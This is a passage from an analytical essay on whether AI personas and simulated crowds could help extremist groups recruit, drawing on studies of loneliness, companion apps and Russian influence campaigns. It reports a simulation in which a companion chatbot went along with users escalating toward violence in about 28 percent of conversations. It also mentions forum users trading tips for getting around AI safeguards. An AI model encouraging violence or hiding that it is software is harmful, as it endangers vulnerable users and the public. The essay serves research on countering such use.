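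These experiments can show cause and effect, which surveys can't, but a laboratory snub lasts only a few minutes, and expressing interest in a group commits participants to nothing. In the surveys that Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled, loneliness was only modestly correlated with radicalism. The correlation with radical attitudes was 0.16 for having few social contacts and −0.12 for social support. Identity fusion, a sense of being one with a group, had a correlation of 0.52 with the intention to take part in violence, although that estimate comes from only 650 people. Plenty of people are lonely without becoming extremists, so a persona that keeps someone company may achieve little unless it also makes him feel that he belongs to the movement.

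*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* cites research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who found that AI companions reduce loneliness over short periods. People who use companion apps generally know they are talking to software, so the relief doesn't depend on believing the companion is human.

A 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned an AI had written them. An operator who hides that his personas are AI would avoid this drop for as long as people don't find out.

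Learning that the nurse and the soldier he befriended were AI personas would probably affect a man more than an AI label affects a companion app's user, because he would also learn that someone had deceived him for months. He might conclude that the movement is a fraud, or he might stay if he has met real members by then. There appears to be no experiment on this, and one would be hard to run ethically because the researchers would have to let people form friendships before destroying them.

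AI companions might compete with extremist groups, since someone who already has company has less need of new comrades. *Relational Machines* argues, to the contrary, that a companion makes people feel less lonely but leaves them at least as isolated as before, and never challenges them as human friends sometimes do. Neither side has data on whether companion users become more or less interested in extremist groups.

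The article does report a simulation from September 2025, in which a researcher played seven kinds of aggrieved user on one companion app, Ourdream AI, and set the companion to be submissive, neutral or dominant. Each user moved from a grievance towards explicit violence, and the researcher scored whether the companion went along. About 28 percent of the conversations reached the final stages with little or no resistance. The companion encouraged accelerationists, who want to hasten society's collapse, and Islamists far more than the others, and it pushed back against far-right users and incels, men who blame women for their lack of a partner.

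One person played every user over a week, and the 28 percent amounts to about 18 conversations, so the differences between ideologies may not be reliable. Dominant companions averaged 1.8 out of 5, while submissive ones averaged 0.4 and tended to steer the conversation away from politics and towards the relationship. If that is typical, software built to be pleasant may be poor at recruiting. A recruiter could give his own personas a different character, but they would lose some of what makes companions appealing.

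### Could agents replace recruiters?

*When AI Agents Recruit*, a 2026 article from the Singapore research institute RSIS, starts from the fact that human recruiters have to sleep. Its example is Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who joined Islamic State in Syria and became one of its most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia. He built a following on Facebook and Telegram by being informal and approachable, and his influence reportedly contributed to a 2016 attack on a bar near Kuala Lumpur. Recruiting this way takes a lot of time for each follower and is hard to replicate.

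According to the article, AI agents could take over much of the work of recruitment. They could look for people who seem vulnerable, approach them through invented personas and keep up a separate conversation with each, leaving the human recruiter to plan. The article predicts that this would increase the scale of recruitment, though it may not fundamentally change how recruitment works.

The idea of using bots to draw people into extremist groups predates today's AI agents. Grabina (2023), in *Automating Extremism*, summarizes an earlier paper by Peter Mantello, Tung Manh Ho and Lena Podoletz, in which bots form an emotional bond with newcomers, introduce them to like-minded people and then pass them on to a human recruiter. The paper compares this to Sergeant Star, a chatbot that answered questions on the US Army's recruitment website. Researchers suggested that such a bot's quick and cheerful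 replies made applicants more motivated to enlist and more at ease than a real person would. But those applicants had chosen to visit the Army's website, and they still had to meet human recruiters before they could join. The chatbot's role was to welcome people who were already interested, and Mantello and colleagues give extremist bots a similar role.

The Lowy Institute reports that users of some extremist forums exchange advice on getting around the safeguards of AI tools, and it worries about lonely people who come across chatbots that extremists have modified. RSIS says, however, that there is currently no evidence of organized use of chatbots for radicalization. The closest case in the companies' reports is the network linked to the Iranian exile movement MEK, and Anthropic doesn't report that anyone joined as a result. Neither the Lowy Institute nor RSIS documents a case of AI personas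 recruiting someone into an extremist group.

More conversation from AI personas will produce more recruits only if a shortage of conversation is what limits recruitment. That may be true of some groups, but others may be limited by whatever comes after the conversation.

### What a persona cannot easily give

AI personas can't meet recruits in person. In the British prison data, people who had encountered both online and offline influences were the most engaged and had the strongest intent, and Kenyon and colleagues think that contact in person hardens people's resolve. An operator could send recruits to meet real members, as Mantello and colleagues imagine, but that requires members near each recruit. A group with twenty supporters won't have them in most towns, so the smallest groups, which have the most to gain from a simulated crowd, are the least able to arrange these meetings.

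A newcomer to a violent group also needs someone to vouch for him, because the group has to worry about informants. Berger describes Islamic State supporters becoming suspicious of users with new accounts who immediately asked for private contact. There were hints that recruiters who doubted a newcomer would suggest that he act alone, so that he couldn't expose the network. Thirty AI personas can easily vouch for one another in front of a newcomer, who may believe them, but they can't vouch for him to a cautious human cell unless it trusts their operator. As AI personas become more common, real extremists will also have more reason to distrust anyone they know only online.

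Members of a group also share danger. Someone who has committed a crime with his friends can't easily leave them or report them, and he may go ahead with an attack because he doesn't want to let them down. AI personas face no such danger. A recruit who believes they are real could feel the same loyalty, but he would never see them prove their commitment by taking a risk.

Practical help is the hardest kind of support for AI personas to replace. In the prison data, access to networks, funding and equipment was much less common among people who had radicalized mainly online, and they had the lowest capability for serious violence. Some practical help can be given online. Among Whittaker's cases, 38 percent had used the internet to support others, for example by advising people who wanted to travel to Syria. But advice on travelling to Islamic State territory was useful because the territory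 and the people waiting there existed, and a real person still has to provide money, a place to stay or a driver.

### People who act alone

A lone attacker, however, may not need anyone to meet him or vouch for him. If he only has to be angry enough and own a knife, encouragement from an AI persona may be sufficient.

Some terrorists fit that description. Roshonara Choudhry, who is in Gill and colleagues' British data set, stabbed the Member of Parliament Stephen Timms in 2010. She had spent months listening to recorded lectures by the al-Qaeda preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, and she told the police that a YouTube video of another preacher, Abdullah Azzam, had convinced her that women, too, had a duty to fight. But cases like hers also weaken the argument that a simulated crowd would matter to radicalization, because recordings seem to have been enough without anyone to talk to.

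Many lone attackers have some contact with others. Gill and colleagues summarize an earlier study of 119 lone attackers, in which 35 percent had interacted online with a wider network of activists. A later study found that lone actors who talked with sympathizers online were also more likely to meet them in person. It concluded that the main distinction was between those who interacted with others and those who did not. In Whittaker's cases, 18 percent acted with no support at all, and 24 percent carried out their plans alone but with guidance from others. Personas would most easily play a role in the second kind of case, by taking the place of the people who gave the guidance.

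Berger found that such specific guidance was rare even among Islamic State's human recruiters, and that most encouragement to commit violence was general. An AI persona could give general encouragement to far more people. Most of them would do nothing, like most of Islamic State's online supporters. Whether reaching more people would lead to more attacks depends on how many susceptible people the human recruiters had failed to reach, which nobody has measured.

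The prison data are somewhat reassuring. Among those who had radicalized mainly online, 85 percent had acted alone, but only 16 percent were attackers. This group was the most likely to announce their intentions online, and the police or security services had disrupted all of their failed plots. Kenyon and colleagues say this contradicts the popular idea that the internet produces undetectable lone terrorists. Personas might make recruits harder to detect if they taught them to keep quiet, but every conversation with a persona also adds to the evidence that investigators can find on a recruit's phone.

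Wholly online networks need even less. Their members post propaganda, harass opponents and encourage other people's violence, and a newcomer can do all of this on the first evening without meeting anyone or handling a weapon. A simulated crowd seems most likely to recruit people into networks like these. Convictions in the online group already fit this pattern, with those for spreading or possessing terrorist material outnumbering those for preparing attacks by about two to one.

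Someone who joins a chat whose other thirty-nine members are all AI personas hasn't joined a group. The personas can't shelter him or help him if he is put on trial. But he may still translate their propaganda and bring in a friend from school, and the friend will then have joined because of someone he knows.

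## Measuring the whole path from exposure to recruitment

Nobody has followed people from first seeing a simulated crowd to joining an extremist group. Studies of real influence campaigns cover only the start of that path. The most detailed ones examine Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 election.

### The people who saw the agency's tweets

The agency's posts appeared in many people's feeds, but a small group of users received most of them. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds between April and November 2016. They estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the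 exposure, but that was only about 15 respondents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 agency posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many agency posts as Democrats and independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump, the agency's preferred candidate.

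The researchers checked whether people with more agency posts in their feeds changed more between the spring and the election. They found no relationship between exposure and opinions on eight policy issues, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or voting. Because a study can miss an effect if it is too small, they also calculated which effects they could rule out. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion and polarization, they ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

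In an earlier study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans twice, in October and November 2017. They, too, found no significant effect. Contact with the agency's accounts, such as liking a tweet or following an account, did not significantly change any of six measures, including dislike of the other party. But only 44 people had their first contact between the two surveys. By the usual formula, a simple comparison of these 44 with the 1,106 who had no contact would reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. An analysis covering a longer period included 213 people with contact and also found no effect, but it measured only how liberal or conservative they considered themselves.

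Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls had little effect because they mostly interacted with people who were already polarized. This is more reassuring about elections than about extremism, because someone who already agrees with a movement can still become willing to act for it. Neither study covered violence or joining a group.

Both studies are also observational, so people who saw the posts may have differed from those who didn't in ways the researchers couldn't measure. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that did find a change in how often Twitter users tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's bots contacted them, but that evidence is correlational too.

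### Changing the conversation

Comparing people who saw a campaign's posts with people who didn't may understate its effect, because the comparison group can hear a widely discussed false story second-hand. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, therefore measured the whole conversation. They tracked 11 false stories from Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign, which claimed that the Ukrainian president or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts and a vineyard. The researchers could trace each story by its keywords because hardly anyone had, for example, mentioned a Bugatti in connection with the president before the campaign did.

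Those keywords appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of posts about the couple on X in the four weeks before a story came out. In the week after, their share of posts rose by 7.6 percentage points and their share of Google searches by 5.3. Posts accusing the president of corruption rose from about 10 to 17 percent of the total, which suggests the stories added to the accusations already circulating. That increase disappeared within a week, and the campaign sustained its influence by releasing new stories.

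Warren and colleagues did not measure what anyone believed. Their study also provides little evidence about simulated crowds, because Storm-1516 spread its stories mainly through paid influencers with real followings. The French government's analysts found no widespread use of bot networks. In the interview Jackson and Hendrix published, a co-author of the study said such a campaign can influence politicians who think the conversation reflects their voters' views. A campaign could affect policy this way, but it is hard to see an equivalent for recruitment, where somebody eventually has to join.

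The evidence that AI helps produce propaganda is stronger. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda site that covered more subjects after adopting AI and remained as persuasive, according to ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch*. DiResta notes that the effect of such output on public opinion is unsettled. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro sees little evidence that online influence campaigns have had major effects, according to a summary of his talk in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025).

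### Invented groups and real protesters

The agency had more visible success in getting people to gather. Its staff created 129 Facebook events between 2015 and 2017, and CNN (2018) found that real Americans had attended some of them. Facebook told the Senate that about 338,300 accounts viewed the events and about 62,500 marked that they were going (Bangor Daily News, *Russians got thousands of Americans to RSVP for phony political events*, 2018).

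Clicking "going" is easy, and Facebook had no data on whether the events took place. TribLive reported that some of the agency's "Florida Goes Trump!" gatherings drew only a handful of people, although hundreds of accounts had said they would attend. Special counsel Robert Mueller found that some rallies drew few or no participants while others drew hundreds, according to KUT's *Confederate Rally in Houston Cited in Mueller Report as Earliest Evidence* (2019).

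The best-known case took place in Houston on 21 May 2016. The agency ran a Facebook page called Heart of Texas, which promoted Texan secession and conservative causes and had 250,000 followers at its peak. It used targeted advertisements to call followers to a protest against the "Islamization of Texas" outside an Islamic centre (Wisconsin Muslim Journal). Another of the agency's pages, United Muslims of America, announced a rival event at the same place. People turned up on both sides, and the encounter was unfriendly, according to Senator Mark Warner (Defense One, 2017).

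Neither organization existed, but the protesters were real people who could meet one another. AI personas can't attend meetings, but the Houston protests suggest that such personas might get strangers to meet in person. That would partly solve the problem for a small group that has no members near its recruits.

The agency could do this without converting anyone. People who followed Heart of Texas had chosen a page about Texan nationalism. Ten days after the Houston protests, the agency, posing as an organizer called Matt Skiber, began asking dozens of existing pro-Trump Facebook groups to help plan a rally near Trump Tower, according to the copy of Mueller's report on RELAYTO. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted in DFRLab's *Mueller Report Roundup* (2019), concluded that the agency's methods, where they worked, did so by exploiting real social tensions. In the petition experiment with chatbots,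 the increase in signatures also came mainly from existing supporters.

Attending a legal protest is also far from joining an extremist group, and there appears to be no study of what the Houston protesters did afterwards. The agency relied on pages with large followings and on more than 3,500 Facebook advertisements, which it bought for about $100,000, so its turnout does not show what a crowd of fake commenters could achieve alone.

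### How the steps combine

An illustration with imaginary numbers shows how small changes along the path add up. Suppose that 100,000 people see a piece of propaganda. It shifts the views of 5 percent of them, 2 percent of those seek contact with the group behind it, and 5 percent of those who seek contact join. That makes 5,000 people with changed views, 100 who seek contact and 5 recruits:

recruits = people reached × share who shift × share who seek contact × share who join

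| Illustration | Reached | Shift | Seek contact | Join | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda alone | 100,000 | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| One step up by a fifth | 100,000 | 6% | 2% | 5% | 6 |
| All steps but the last up by a fifth | 100,000 | 6% | 2.4% | 5% | 7.2 |
| All three steps up by a fifth | 100,000 | 6% | 2.4% | 6% | 8.6 |
| Twice the reach, nothing else changed | 200,000 | 5% | 2% | 5% | 10 |

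Each step applies only to the people who completed the one before, so gains multiply. If the rate at each of three steps rose by a fifth, 5 recruits would become 5 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 8.6, a 73 percent increase. Losses multiply too, so if a crowd led a fifth more people to seek contact but sounded so artificial that a fifth fewer shifted their views, the total would fall from 5 to 4.8.

Doubling the reach does more than improving every step by a fifth, and automation has its clearest advantage in reach. But reach is easy to overstate, because posting twice as often may mostly show more posts to the same few heavy users, like the 15 people in Eady's sample. New audiences may also be less receptive. If the second 100,000 people were half as likely to shift, doubling the reach would bring 7.5 recruits instead of 10. The later steps could weaken too, because people who were persuaded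 only by a crowd may be less committed than those persuaded by the post alone.

The last step can limit the total in two ways. If the group still insists on meeting newcomers, and personas therefore can't raise the share who join, gains of a fifth at each of the other two steps bring only 7.2 recruits. If the group's few members have time to check only five newcomers a year, it will have five recruits however many people write to it. An online network that anyone can join in an evening has neither limit.

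### Why no trial has measured recruitment

A direct test would show propaganda with a simulated crowd to one random group and the same propaganda without the crowd to another, and then count the recruits. The standard formula for the number of people each group needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the recruitment rates without and with the crowd. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise in recruitment from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 would take about 785,000 people per group. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on AI persuasion, the largest so far, had about 77,000 participants in total. Detecting the rise from 5 to 6 recruits per 100,000 in the illustration would take about 8.6 million people per group.

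The numbers are this large because almost nobody in either group would be recruited. With 785,000 people in each group, researchers should expect about 79 recruits without the crowd and 118 with it, so the result would depend on a difference of about 39 people. They would also have to find out who had joined an organization that hides its membership. If a questionnaire wrongly counted one participant in every thousand as a recruit, it would add about 785 false recruits to each group, far more than the real ones.

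The ethical problem is more serious than the cost, because the researchers would have helped those 39 extra recruits join an extremist group. Bail and colleagues call even a field experiment with troll-style political messages "highly unethical", and the University of Zurich's covert test on Reddit caused an outcry even though its subjects were much milder. Asking for consent would deal with the deception but not the harm, and it would warn participants to look out for fake people.

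### What researchers can measure instead

Studies that measure attitudes need far fewer people than studies that count recruits. Suppose that sympathy for an extremist movement follows a bell curve, and that only the most sympathetic 1 in 10,000 people join. If a crowd of AI personas made everyone more sympathetic by 0.1 standard deviations, about 1.5 in 10,000 would join. Researchers could detect the shift in sympathy with about 1,600 people in each group, but would need about 785,000 in each to detect the rise in recruitment.

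The saving depends on the unverified assumption that the crowd moves the most sympathetic people as much as everyone else. A crowd might win over mild sympathizers and leave committed ones unchanged, or do the reverse.

Eady and colleagues' null results on the agency rule out most effects above 0.2 standard deviations, but not smaller ones. By the same arithmetic, if sympathy for an extremist movement rose by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people past the threshold would more than double, to about 2.2 in 10,000. A study can therefore correctly report no meaningful change in average opinion and still miss a change that matters a great deal to a recruiter. This is not evidence that the agency had such an effect, because the researchers' estimates were close to zero and concerned ordinary policy issues.

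Harmless analogues let researchers observe behaviour as well as attitudes. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained real videos by influencers who portray China favourably, others contained Chinese state media, and the rest contained neither. The influencer videos improved people's views of China. State media worsened them, although the researchers had expected it to help China's image too.

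This is a reason to expect personas posing as ordinary people to do better than a group's official channel. But the experiment tested messengers rather than crowds, and it measured opinions straight after the videos. Its ethical safeguards are a useful model. Participants agreed in advance that they might see Chinese government content, and afterwards received an explanation and other points of view.

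Researchers could build a forum in the same way, show everyone an appeal to join a walking club, and vary how many AI personas praise it. Counting who turned up would then cover the whole path from exposure to joining. If 5 percent came without the crowd of personas and 7.5 percent with it, about 1,500 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The trial would show whether a crowd can make people join something, but joining a walking club does not involve breaking the law or deceiving family. Those risks might make a crowd's reassurance matter more, or they might deter people regardless of it.

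Platforms have the most relevant data on real extremism. They know which users saw a network's posts, when the posts disappeared, and whether those users later searched for the group or clicked through to its private channels. Comparing those users' behaviour before and after a takedown could show whether the network had been moving them toward recruitment.

Outsiders can rarely make that comparison. When Twitter removed the agency's tweets, it also deleted other users' retweets of them, so Bail and colleagues could not include the retweets in their measure. Platforms also tend to remove a network when it is growing or has attracted attention, so interest in the group might have changed even without the removal. The study of Russian holidays avoids this problem because trolling fell on those days for reasons unrelated to American politics.

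A platform could create similar variation itself in the days before it removes a network, by hiding the fake comments from a random half of the people who see the posts. The experiment wouldn't show anyone more fake comments than they would have seen otherwise, although critics could fairly ask why the platform didn't hide them from everyone. The difference between the halves would be the combined effect of the crowd and any arguments in its comments. Even a large platform would probably have too few recruits for a useful comparison, but it could compare how many people in each half followed a link to the group.

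### Has radicalization become faster?

A crowd might also shorten the path without adding recruits. Peter Neumann, a terrorism researcher at King's College London, says that extremists' use of AI has produced a "turbo-radicalization" that takes a few months and sometimes only weeks. *Young and Alone Online* (Ellerton, 2026) reports his claim but gives no figures for it. Neumann's impression may well be right, but radicalization within months is not new, as Roshonara Choudhry's case shows.

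Measuring how long radicalization takes requires a start date and an end date. The end date is usually that of an arrest or attack, since that is when a case becomes known. The start date might come from the first extremist search on a suspect's phone, a relative's recollection or the suspect's own account. Court files and prison assessments contain such dates for some offenders. However, the measured time can shrink even if nobody is radicalizing faster.

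Earlier arrest is one way this could happen. Suppose a man starts sharing terrorist videos six months after he first becomes interested and would begin planning an attack after eighteen. If the police once caught people like him at the planning stage and now arrest them for the videos, the recorded time falls from eighteen months to six. Neumann himself urges security services to focus on online activity and praises Austria's use of undercover investigators online. Such work should produce earlier arrests.

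Suspects are also getting younger. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2024 that 13 percent of the people it was investigating for involvement in terrorism were under 18, a threefold increase in three years. Somebody arrested at 15 can't have spent a decade drifting towards violence, so more teenage suspects will lower the average time to radicalize. Teenagers may also radicalize faster than adults for reasons unrelated to AI.

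Short video could also speed up the process without a simulated crowd. A person can watch dozens of clips in an evening, and a recommendation system can supply more of whatever held his attention, even if people made every clip and every comment is genuine. Because short video, chatbots and AI-made propaganda all spread within a few years of one another, a trend over time can't separate their effects.

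Recent cases also look fast because the slower ones haven't reached the courts yet. If half of the people who become extremists take six months and the other half take three years, then of those who first saw the propaganda in January 2026, only the fast half could have reached the courts by December. Their average would be six months, but the average for the whole group would be 21. Researchers can correct for this by estimating how many cases are still to come, but an expert going by recent arrests will tend to see only the fast ones.

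A fair test of whether AI personas accelerate radicalization would compare people who encountered them with people who did not, matched for age, period and policing. Seized phones could help if investigators can identify the personas. If a suspect was already praising attacks before the first persona answered him, the personas did not start his radicalization, though they could still have accelerated it. If he went from curiosity to a plan in the weeks after the replies began, the personas are a plausible cause, but so is anything else he started watching or reading in those weeks.
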